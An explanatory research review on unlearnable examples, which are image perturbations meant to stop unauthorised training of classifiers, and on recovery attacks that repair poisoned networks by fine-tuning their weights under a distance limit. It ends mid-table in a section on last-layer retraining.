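# Can unlearnable data be made useful again by modifying a trained model's weights?

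## What are unlearnable examples, and what does it mean to undo them?

Unlearnable examples are training data altered slightly before being published, so that a machine-learning model trained on them performs badly on unaltered data. A person sees no difference between an altered photograph and the original. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, gave the technique its name and its best-known method. They had in mind people who post selfies but do not want them used to train face-recognition systems.

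Unlearnable examples are meant to protect data from unauthorized training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that one company collected more than three billion face images without asking the people in them. Artists and picture agencies have sued developers of image generators over scraped work, and the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. But lawsuits come after the misuse, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that content owners' own chance to intervene comes earlier, before their content enters a training pipeline. Researchers still test unlearnable examples mainly on image classifiers, but *TextCloak* (2026) extends the idea to text for fine-tuning large language models, and *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) extends it to paired images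 and text.

The damage from the protection is in the trained network, so someone who has already trained a bad model on protected data could perhaps repair it by changing its weights.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an image's pixel values into a probability for each label. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights, written together as $\theta$. ResNet-18, the standard network in most of these studies, has about eleven million weights.

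Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With ten classes and no idea which is right, the network gives each a probability of one tenth, and the loss is $-\ln(1/10) \approx 2.3$. If it is nearly certain of the correct label, the loss is nearly zero. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the $N$ training images as small as possible:

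$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the network. Gradient descent does the searching. It works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of images. A full pass through the training set is an epoch. The size of each step depends on the gradient, so when the loss gets close to zero the weights more or less stop moving. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from weights that some earlier training produced instead of from random ones.

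Researchers measure the result by clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images, unseen in training, that the network labels correctly. Most experiments use two small benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so guessing scores 1%. A ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 reaches about 95%, and perfect protection would reduce that to 10%.

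### How to build the perturbation

The protective perturbation $\delta_i$ is the small change added to image $x_i$. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the usual limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Researchers treat changes of that size as invisible.

Within the budget, the aim is to make the eventual model as bad as possible on clean data. Formally this is a problem with another problem nested inside it:

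$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x), y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

The right-hand part describes training a network on the perturbed images, and the left-hand part is that network's loss on clean images. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that each update to the perturbations would require running the whole training and then differentiating back through it. Practical methods solve an easier problem instead.

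**Error-minimising noise** is the method of Huang and colleagues, and it goes in what looks like the wrong direction. It makes the training loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The two minimisations alternate. The person protecting the data trains their own network, the surrogate, for a few steps. They then hold its weights fixed and adjust each image's pixels to lower the surrogate's loss, clipping any change that exceeds the budget. They repeat both steps until the surrogate's error falls below a set threshold. If the noise alone brings the loss to almost zero, there is almost no gradient left from which a network could learn about the picture. On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%.

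**Error-maximising noise** starts from a network already trained on clean data, with its weights $\theta^*$ fixed, and changes each image so as to raise that network's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

These are the "adversarial examples" long used to make trained models misclassify, here put into the training set with their original labels. A variant pushes every image of one class towards a chosen wrong class. Huang and colleagues had tried this type of noise and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning when each image had its own perturbation. Fowl and colleagues found that it could, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 94.56% to 6.25%. They ran 250 optimisation steps per image where the earlier work ran 20, which probably explains a good part of the difference, though the set-ups differed in other ways too.

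A score of 6.25% is worse than guessing, so the network must have learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling the perturbed images with the class the original network mistook them for. Models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean images, so the noise had added usable features of one class to images labelled as another.

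**Hand-made shortcuts** need no surrogate or gradients. A shortcut is an easy pattern that predicts the label in the protected data but is absent from clean data. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced OPS, which picks one pixel position and one extreme colour for each class and paints that pixel in every image of the class. With 32 × 32 positions and eight colours, there are 8,192 candidates. OPS scores each by its average difference from the original images, divided by how much that difference varies from image to image, and uses the candidate with the highest score. The chosen pixel can change completely, which breaks the 8/255 budget, but the rest of the image stays the same. ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data scored 15.56%.

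A perturbation can be class-wise, meaning every image in a class gets the same one, or sample-wise, meaning each image gets its own. CIFAR-10 needs only ten class-wise perturbations. Class-wise noise takes less work to make and, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, reduced test accuracy further (to 16.42% against 19.93% on CIFAR-10, and to about 4% against 15% on CIFAR-100). It is also easier to expose, because anyone who has one original image can subtract it from the published version and then remove the same noise from the whole class.

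How much protection these methods give depends on who trains the model. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review with its own experiments, retested several methods under the same conditions. The tests included ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
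|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.50% | 77.57% | 70.86% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 13.27% | 23.41% | 3.84% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 20.61% | 25.37% | 9.07% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 9.10% | 35.13% | 7.05% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 32.88% | 22.93% | 14.02% |

*Clean test accuracy after training on each version of the data, as measured by Zhang and colleagues.*

Accuracy with OPS was about twice what Wu and colleagues had reported for the same architecture. The review also covers a family of methods that move a network's internal representation of an image away from the original or towards an unrelated target.

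### Why the network learns the pattern before the picture

A little arithmetic helps explain why a change too faint to see can matter more to a network than the ship or the horse in the photograph.

Suppose a dataset has only two classes, ships and horses, and each image is CIFAR-sized, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1. Let $s$ be a random speckle with 3,072 entries, each +1 or −1. We add $\tfrac{8}{255}s$ to every ship and subtract it from every horse, which changes each value by at most about 3% of its range.

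The simplest detector multiplies each value of the image by the matching entry of $s$ and adds up the results. The speckle contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about +96, for a ship and −96 for a horse. The picture itself contributes very little, because the signs are random and light and dark areas mostly cancel. If the values typically vary around their average by 0.25, the picture shifts the total by about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, in either direction. Ships therefore score around +96 and horses around −96, and the two groups do not overlap, because a tiny change adds up when it is repeated consistently over thousands of values. A detector for hulls or legs would take far longer to build, because they vary in shape, angle and colour.

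At the start of training the network gives each class a probability of one half, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Each image pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability still missing from its correct label, which starts at 0.5. Gradient descent strengthens the speckle detector fastest, since nothing else in the images follows the label so closely. Suppose the network's output (its log-odds for "ship") reaches one tenth of the detector's sum, about 9.6. The probability of the right label is then 0.9999, the loss is about 0.00007, and the push on the weights has shrunk by a factor of several thousand, so the weights that might have come to respond to hulls hardly change. When this network is given an ordinary ship, the detector returns only the leftover 14 or so, positive or negative by chance, and the network's answer is a guess.

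Real networks behave similarly. Wu and colleagues added the perturbation from one image to an image of a different class, and labelled the result with the first image's class. A normally trained ResNet-18 predicted that label about 10% of the time, which is chance level. One trained on error-minimising noise predicted it 49% of the time, and one trained on OPS 72%. They also measured how far the weights had moved from their random starting point when training accuracy first reached 90%. The distance was much shorter with OPS than with clean data.

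The speed at which a network learns the perturbation matters. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) finds that the strongest error-maximising perturbation does less harm if the network trains for fewer epochs. Random noise applied class-wise also works late in training, but Huang and colleagues could get round it by stopping at about the fifteenth epoch, which did not work against error-minimising noise.

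The toy speckle is linear, so a weighted sum is enough to read it. Yu and colleagues found that this is also true of several real methods. Given only the perturbations, a linear model sorted error-minimising noise into its classes with 100% accuracy on the data it was fitted to, compared with 49.9% on clean images. They then generated simple linearly separable patterns in seconds, without optimisation, and got protection as strong as that of methods that need dozens of hours on ImageNet, a far larger image collection.

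But linearity can't fully explain the protection. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in autoregressive perturbations, local patterns in which neighbouring pixels depend on one another. A linear model classifies these perturbations less accurately than clean images, yet they still protect the data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data keep more than 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks can fall to 10%, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on depth.

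### Poisoning as protection

Making data unlearnable is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to harm the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls it availability poisoning when the harm is indiscriminate and makes the whole model useless, and clean-label poisoning when the person tampering controls the examples but not their labels. Unlearnable examples are usually both. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from sabotage by intent, since the person doing the poisoning owns the data and wants to keep others from exploiting it.

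Papers on unlearnable examples use conflicting terms for the two sides. Fowl and colleagues call the person who perturbs the data the "poisoner" and the person who trains on it the "victim". Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call the perturbation a defence and learning from it an attack. Zhu and colleagues call the person who perturbs the data the attacker. The terms *data owner*, for whoever perturbs and publishes the data, and *unauthorised trainer*, for whoever trains on it without permission, avoid this confusion.

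The data owner must perturb the data before publishing it and cannot revise the perturbation later. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the owner can experiment on a surrogate model but has no access to the trainer's model and does not know how it will be trained. The trainer has the labelled, perturbed data and unlimited time, but does not know the exact perturbation. They can treat the data before or during training, for instance by compressing the images, augmenting them (random crops, colour changes) or trying to remove the noise. They can also train a model first and repair its weights afterwards.

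### Three meanings of "undone"

A claim that someone has undone the protection could mean quite different things.

One is *restored accuracy*, meaning that the damaged model now classifies clean images well. This matters to a trainer who wants a working product, and it is easy to measure. Wang and colleagues report a "recovery attack" that fine-tuned a poisoned ResNet-18 on a small set of clean images while keeping its weights close to where they started. This raised clean accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%.

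Another is *extracted knowledge*, meaning that the trainer has gained something from the protected data that they could not have got without it. This matters more to the data owner. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' standard for protection is that a model trained on a mixture of clean and protected data should do no better than one trained on the clean part alone. Huang and colleagues had already run that comparison on CIFAR-10, with 80% of the images protected by sample-wise noise. Training on the mixture gave 86.85% accuracy, and training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so most of the accuracy came from the clean images. The remaining two and a half points may reflect a small amount of knowledge extracted from the protected images.

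The last is *deleting the perturbation's effect*, which means changing the weights to what they would have been if the network had never seen the perturbed data. This is the goal of machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The result is compared with a model retrained from scratch without those data, and a high score on clean images does not show that the two match.

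Any of these can happen without the others. A trainer who discards the poisoned weights and retrains from scratch on enough clean images gets an accurate network with no trace of the perturbation, but that network has learned nothing from the protected data. A network can score near chance and still contain features that are useful for recognising clean images, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found for several kinds of perturbation. Such a network has learned something useful from the protected data despite its low accuracy. A repaired network may also label clean images correctly while still responding to the perturbation whenever it appears.

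So the published results bear on different claims. Wang and colleagues' jump to nearly 80% is direct evidence of restored accuracy. It is much weaker evidence of extracted knowledge, because the repair used clean images, which carry knowledge of their own. Separating the two requires knowing what accuracy the same clean images would have produced without the poisoned network. Tests of machine unlearning bear on deletion. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three approaches they tried could match retraining at removing the protected data without hurting the model elsewhere.

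## How much accuracy does a small change to the weights restore?

Anyone with a poisoned classifier, meaning one trained on unlearnable examples, can try to repair it by fine-tuning it on some clean images. People have repaired damaged networks this way for years. The recovery attack, which Wang and colleagues call a "new threat" in their conference slides, also limits how far the weights may move. This limit makes the attack a way to measure how close the poisoned weights are to weights that classify clean images well. If a network goes from 10% to 80% accuracy while its weights barely change, the two sets of weights must be close together.

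### The attack step by step

The trainer needs the poisoned weights $\hat\theta$, a small set of clean labelled images, and a radius $\eta$. The radius is the largest distance the weights may move, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all weights.

Starting from $\hat\theta$, the trainer repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and work out the gradient of the loss at the current weights $\theta_t$.
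2. Make an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$, which leads to provisional weights $u$.
3. Measure how far $u$ is from $\hat\theta$. If the distance is no more than $\eta$, keep $u$.
4. If the distance is greater than $\eta$, move $u$ back in a straight line towards $\hat\theta$ until it is exactly $\eta$ away.

In symbols:

$$u = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\eta}{\|u-\hat\theta\|_2}\right)(u-\hat\theta)$$

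The second formula is the projection, and the whole procedure goes by the name of projected stochastic gradient descent.

Suppose a network had only two weights, and a gradient step left them 0.9 and 1.2 away from their starting values. The distance from the start is $\sqrt{0.81+1.44} = 1.5$. If $\eta$ is 1, the projection divides both changes by 1.5, which gives changes of 0.6 and 0.8 and a distance of 1. This is the closest permitted point to the one the gradient step reached.

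The attack continues after the weights reach the limit. The next gradient step may point partly outwards and partly along the surface of the sphere. The projection cancels the outward part but keeps most of the rest, so the weights can move along the surface towards a better position.

Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and plotted the results for radii from 0 to 2. The point at radius 0 is the poisoned classifier, and every other point is a network fine-tuned under the limit set by its radius.

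It is less clear why a trainer would accept a limit, since someone who owns the network can change the weights freely. Wang and colleagues suggest that distance might matter in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and a central server merges their weights, sometimes after discarding apparent outliers. A participant who had trained on protected data could repair the network slightly and upload it without setting off the filter. However, the radius measures distance from the participant's own poisoned weights, while a server would compare the upload with what the other participants sent. A small change would therefore pass the filter only if the poisoned weights would already have passed.

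The attack is more useful for comparing how easily networks trained on different perturbations can recover, given the same radius and the same clean images.

### What it restored

Wang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise added. They then ran the attack using a random 1% to 20% of the original, clean training images. Accuracy jumped to nearly 80% with only 5–10% of the set, which is 2,500 to 5,000 images, or 250 to 500 per class.

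A later test used 20% of the clean training set and randomly cropped, flipped and rotated the images, as in ordinary training. The attack raised the accuracy of the classifier trained on error-minimising noise from 11.89% to 78.55%. Normal training on clean CIFAR-10 data gives about 95%, so the attack recovered roughly four-fifths of the accuracy lost to the protection. The first experiment achieved a similar result with 5–10% of the images, so the additional clean data seem to have made little difference.

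On CIFAR-100, the same attack reached 43.01% accuracy, well below the roughly 71% from clean training. However, a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set has only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and there are ten times as many classes to distinguish.

Most of the recovery happened within a radius of 1, especially on CIFAR-10. Letting the weights move twice as far added comparatively little.

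OPS, the one-pixel method, resisted repair better than PUE on one measure but worse on another. PUE is a perturbation that Wang and colleagues designed to resist repair. With 20% of the clean data, classifiers trained on PUE recovered to 72.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and those trained on OPS recovered less. OPS therefore also held up better than error-minimising noise. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on the test images themselves to estimate the best accuracy available within each radius. As the radius grew, accuracy for OPS quickly overtook accuracy for PUE, so OPS was the more vulnerable of the two on this measure.

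The two OPS curves suggest that some weights near the poisoned classifier fit clean test images, but that gradient descent on a sample of clean training images does not find them. Wang and colleagues think OPS may shift the data distribution so effectively that suitable clean samples are hard to find. Another possible reason is that the poisoned network has few features for recognising objects, so the repair has to build them from the clean images. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that a network learning from OPS stays close to its random starting weights, which is consistent with this. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

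### How small is a distance of 1?

If a total distance of 1 is spread evenly over the 11 million or so weights of a ResNet-18, each weight changes by

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0003$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Even if the changes are uneven, 0.0003 is still their root-mean-square size. Weights in the large late layers of a ResNet-18, which hold most of the total, typically start training at around 0.01 or 0.02, so the average change is a few per cent of that at most.

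Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the same kind of protected data, with different random starting weights and batch orders, and found that the differences between corresponding weights had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Over 11 million weights, the distance between two such networks is roughly $0.01 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or 33. The recovery attack achieved most of its accuracy gain within about a thirtieth of that distance.

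The change doesn't have to be spread evenly. A distance of 1 also allows 10,000 weights to change by 0.01 each while the rest stay fixed, or a single weight to change by 1, so the radius alone doesn't identify which weights moved.

### Why a small move can change so much

The arithmetic of the toy speckle applies to weights as well as pixels.

A unit in the last block of ResNet-18 adds up 4,608 inputs (a 3 × 3 patch across 512 channels), each multiplied by its own weight. Suppose the inputs are around 1 in size and the weights around 0.02, with random signs. Most of the products cancel, so the total is typically about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4{,}608}$, or 1.4.

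If every weight changes by 0.0003 with a random sign, the changes also mostly cancel, and the total shifts by only about 0.02. If each change has the same sign as its input, the changes add up, and the total shifts by 4,608 × 0.0003, which is again about 1.4. Changing each weight by 1.5% can therefore shift the unit's output by as much as its usual size. Real images differ from one another, so no single set of changes can match the signs of the inputs this well for all of them. However, the network has many layers, and a shift in one layer changes the input to the next.

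Gradient descent finds changes that line up. For a small move $v$ away from the poisoned weights, the loss on clean images changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta+v)-\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\cdot v$$

Moving the weights a small distance $\eta$ directly against the gradient lowers the loss by about $\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\|$, more than any other move of that length. A move of the same length in a random direction typically changes the loss by only $\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\|/\sqrt{d}$, about 3,300 times less for ResNet-18. The approximation fails over longer distances, but it shows why the length of a move does not reliably predict its effect on the loss.

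The gradient is also large at the start of the repair. Clean images don't contain the perturbation that kept the training loss near zero, so the network often gets them wrong, sometimes with high confidence. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is about 4.6, and the gradient with respect to that label's logit is at 99% of its maximum size. Switching to clean data therefore immediately ends the stall that kept the network from learning about the pictures.

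Wang and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that unlearnable examples are not robust to uncertainty in a classifier's weights. This holds for a trainer who uses clean images to choose the change to the weights, but much less well for accidental differences between training runs. Several research groups have trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, and their networks reached clean accuracies between about 12% and 21%. The weights of those networks almost certainly differed by far more than 1, yet the protection worked on all of them, so it seems to tolerate chance differences much larger than the deliberate change that defeats it.

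Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18 that rescales each layer's outputs to a fixed range, also makes distance in weights a less reliable measure of change. Halving all the weights in a layer just before a batch-normalisation step leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged, because the rescaling compensates, but it makes a move of length 1 twice as large relative to those weights. The same radius can therefore allow a bigger effective change in one network than in another, depending on how long each trained and how strongly the training shrank its weights.

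Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of what passes through each layer. Fine-tuning on clean images normally updates these averages, but a limit on how far the weights can move may not cover them, because they aren't usually counted as weights. Unless the experimenter freezes the averages or includes them in the distance, changes to them can account for part of the improvement.

### Six methods on three datasets

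Error-minimising noise and OPS are only two of the available perturbations, and CIFAR images are small. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on a wider range. Their study extends the earlier result but isn't an independent replication, because Derui Wang and Minhui Xue worked on both.

The tests used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on six kinds of perturbation: class-wise error-minimising noise, sample-wise error-minimising noise, targeted error-maximising noise, a two-pixel version of OPS, PUE, and Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), a variant of error-minimising noise meant to keep working across training methods and datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a hundred classes from ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.

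Each attack used 10% of the clean training set. It made 60 passes through those images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on the other two datasets, with random crops and flips on all three datasets, plus rotations on CIFAR-100 and colour changes on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack took a tenth of the computation of the original training, which also made 60 passes but used the full training set instead of 5,000 images.

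On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially for every method as the radius grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations create only a "shallow obstruction" to learning about clean data. They argue that researchers should judge protection by how a network performs after small changes to its weights as well as by its accuracy at the end of training, which would make low accuracy at the end of training weak evidence that the data are safe.

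Classifiers trained on targeted error-maximising noise regained accuracy especially well, although this noise had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any of the other five types. A likely reason is that such noise contains usable but mislabelled features, as Fowl and colleagues found. A network trained on it may already detect the features of a horse but have learned to give them the wrong label, and correcting the label should take a smaller change to the weights than learning the features. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

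On ImageNet, all the methods were less sensitive to changes in the weights than on the small datasets, and OPS and TUE in particular appeared to resist the attack. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as strength, because both methods had protected the data poorly in the first place. Since the two methods had taken away little accuracy, a repair could restore only a little.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
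|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 81.2 | 67.0 | 16.2 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 73.9 | 61.8 | 45.7 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 85.4 | 63.8 | 57.0 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 61.6 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 84.4 | 69.9 | 7.3 |

*Percentage points of clean accuracy that ResNet-18 lost to each perturbation before any repair, calculated from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report.*

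On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 scored 63.42% when trained on clean images, 56.86% when trained on OPS and 56.16% when trained on TUE. Even a perfect attack could have raised the last two scores by only about seven points, so their recovery curves were bound to look flat. The cause of the small drop is fairly clear for OPS, which alters only one or two pixels of a large photograph. The random cropping in ordinary training easily weakens such a small change. Zhang and colleagues even found that adding more OPS-protected ImageNet images to the training set helped the network learn about clean ones.

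The table's ImageNet figures come from networks trained on a fifth of the available images. In the recovery tests, the class-wise methods, including OPS, used all the images in their hundred classes, while the sample-wise methods, including TUE, used a fifth. Class-wise error-minimising noise protects ImageNet better when it covers more images, so its classifier may have been less accurate before the attack than the table implies. The difference in image counts also makes it risky to rank the methods against each other on ImageNet.

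Weak protection only partly explains why the ImageNet classifiers were less sensitive to the attack than the CIFAR ones. Targeted error-maximising noise had lowered ImageNet accuracy by 57 points and sample-wise error-minimising noise by 46, so both left plenty of accuracy to restore, yet classifiers trained on data with either noise were still less sensitive. The reason may be the size and variety of the photographs, which give a limited change to the weights more to correct. But the ImageNet attack also used a step size of 0.1, ten times that of the CIFAR attacks, and the same radius may have been a smaller relative change for networks with larger weights. Running the attack on ImageNet with several step sizes, and with a radius scaled to the size of each network's weights, would help to separate these explanations.

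## Is the restored accuracy recovered knowledge or new learning?

The rise in accuracy from 12% to nearly 80% is evidence of recovered knowledge only if a network that has never seen protected data gains less accuracy from training on the clean images used in the repair.

### What the clean images can teach on their own

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random starting weights on different fractions of clean CIFAR-10. They then repeated the training with the rest of the dataset added, protected by error-minimising noise.

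| Clean images | Clean images only | With the rest added, sample-wise noise | With the rest added, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (20%) | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 20,000 (40%) | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 30,000 (60%) | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 40,000 (80%) | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 50,000 (100%) | 94.95% | – | – |

*Clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as measured by Huang and colleagues.*

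A network trained only on 10,000 clean images reached 84.30% accuracy. The recovery attack of Wang and colleagues used the same number of clean images and reached 78.55% for error-minimising noise and 72.37% for PUE. On these figures, a trainer who only wanted an accurate model would have done better to train a new network on the clean images than to repair the poisoned one.

That does not prove the poisoned network contributed nothing, because the training recipes differ, and the limit on how far the weights could move may have lowered the repaired network's accuracy. The clean-only figures look dependable. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.16% for a ResNet-18 trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, almost exactly midway between the table's scores for 40% and 60%.

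The comparison might come out differently with fewer clean images. In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues reached nearly 80% with only 5–10% of the training set, and the table stops at 20%. Its pattern allows a rough guess at the rest. Going from 40,000 clean images to 20,000 raises the error from 6.25% to 10.23%, and going from 20,000 to 10,000 raises it to 15.70%, so each halving multiplies the error by about 1.5 or 1.6. If that continued, training from scratch would reach about 75% with 5,000 images and about 60% with 2,500. (It can't continue much further: at 500 images, or 1%, the rule predicts an error of at least 100%.)

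If the guess is about right, the repaired network beat training from scratch by a few points at 5,000 images and perhaps by much more at 2,500. So the case that the poisoned network contributed something is strongest with the fewest images, and a measured baseline there would be far more useful than this extrapolation.

### What the protected images add

The last two columns of the table show whether the protected images help someone who already has clean ones. Adding 40,000 protected images to 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points. Adding the same images without protection would have raised it by 10.65 points, so the protected images gave roughly a quarter of their normal benefit. In the other rows the share ranges from about a fifth to a half, though some of those gains are only half a point and could be due to chance.

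Researchers disagree about how to interpret gains of this size. Huang and colleagues treat the two sets of scores as similar and conclude that the protected data "will not contribute to model training". Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 91.16% to 92.51% when they added a half protected by error-minimising noise to their clean half, and they count this as a failure of the protection. They are right by the strict standard that a mixture should do no better than its clean part. But neither experiment isolates the cause of the gain. The network may have learned about the contents of the protected images, or the images may have helped in a more general way, for instance by adding weight updates to each epoch.

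Zhang and colleagues also built a perturbation that lowers accuracy when the protected images are added to clean training data. They aimed to raise the Bayes error, the error rate that even an ideal classifier cannot avoid because the classes overlap. Their method uses a ResNet-18 to turn each image into a list of features, then alters the pixels, within the usual 8/255, so that images from different classes have similar features. A network trained on a clean half and a half protected this way scored 69.68%, more than 21 points below one trained on the clean half alone. The low score still doesn't rule out that the network contains useful features.

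For example, Huang and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on clean photographs of 10,525 people and on photographs of 50 others protected with error-minimising noise. The network identified the protected people in only 16% of their clean photographs, against 86% for everyone else. But its internal features were still good for judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person. When Huang and colleagues protected everyone in the training set, this ability almost disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.53, compared with 0.998 after clean training. The noise had largely stopped the network from learning to compare faces, so the first network had evidently learned this from the clean photographs of the other 10,525 people.

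### What the "best possible" curves measure

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test images, after which the one trained on error-minimising noise reached 100% test accuracy and the one trained on PUE reached 99.55%. They call this the best possible accuracy, and it fits their definition of a dataset's true learnability, the highest test accuracy that any permitted weights can achieve. However, the attack finds those weights by training on the test labels.

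The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, as many as 20% of the training set. The two curves therefore come from the same procedure with the same amount of data, and differ only in whether the model is scored on the same images used to repair it. In effect, the "best possible" curve shows training accuracy. The gap between 100% and 78.55% is the usual difference between a network's accuracy on images it has been fitted to and its accuracy on other images.

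A network of this size can fit 10,000 labels without learning anything that carries over to new images. Choosing one label out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so all 10,000 labels take about 33,000 bits, and ResNet-18 has more than 300 weights per bit. The curve shows that weights close to the poisoned ones can label these particular images correctly, but it isn't evidence that the poisoned network held any information about ships.

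Two checks that take little compute would help distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. The first is to shuffle the labels of the test images and run the attack again. If accuracy still climbs to 100%, the curve measures how much the model can memorise within that radius. The second is to fit the weights to half the test images and measure accuracy on the other half.

The curves also depend on how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its weights. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on a surrogate for PUE, trained with large random disturbances added to its weights. Even fitting the test images raised its accuracy to only 15.31%, compared with 99.55% for a classifier trained on PUE in the ordinary way. When a network has been trained to tolerate large disturbances, moving its weights a short distance hardly changes its output, whatever it has learned about images.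 For the same reason, OPS may look more vulnerable than PUE on this measure only because a network trained on OPS can memorise more within a given distance.

### Retraining only the last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran a better test of what poisoned networks have learned, called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting. Most of a ResNet-18 is a feature extractor that turns an image into 512 numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers to score each label. Last-layer retraining freezes the extractor and fits only a new last layer on clean data, which has 5,130 parameters when there are ten classes. The new layer can combine the existing features differently but can't create new ones.

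They trained ResNet-18 for 60 epochs on each of eleven protected versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the weights after every epoch. For each saved network, they computed its 512 features on a random tenth of the clean training set (5,000 images), rescaled each feature to the same spread, and fitted a new last layer by logistic regression. They then measured accuracy on the clean test set. As a control, they did the same with an untrained ResNet-18, which reached 35.97% because even random filters preserve some differences between images.

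Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA) compute their noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Robust Unlearnable Examples are error-minimising noise strengthened against adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the images during training. Yu and colleagues generated the linearly separable patterns in seconds. Regions-4 tints four square blocks of each image according to the image's class.

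| Perturbation | Ordinary training | New last layer, best saved network | Difference from random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, targeted | 7.96% | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Regions-4, class-wise | 10.32% | 48.09% | +12.12 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) | 15.35% | 47.70% | +11.73 |
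| Linearly separable patterns | 25.75% | 43.31% | +7.34 |
| Robust Unlearnable Examples | 26.86% | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% | +3.59 |
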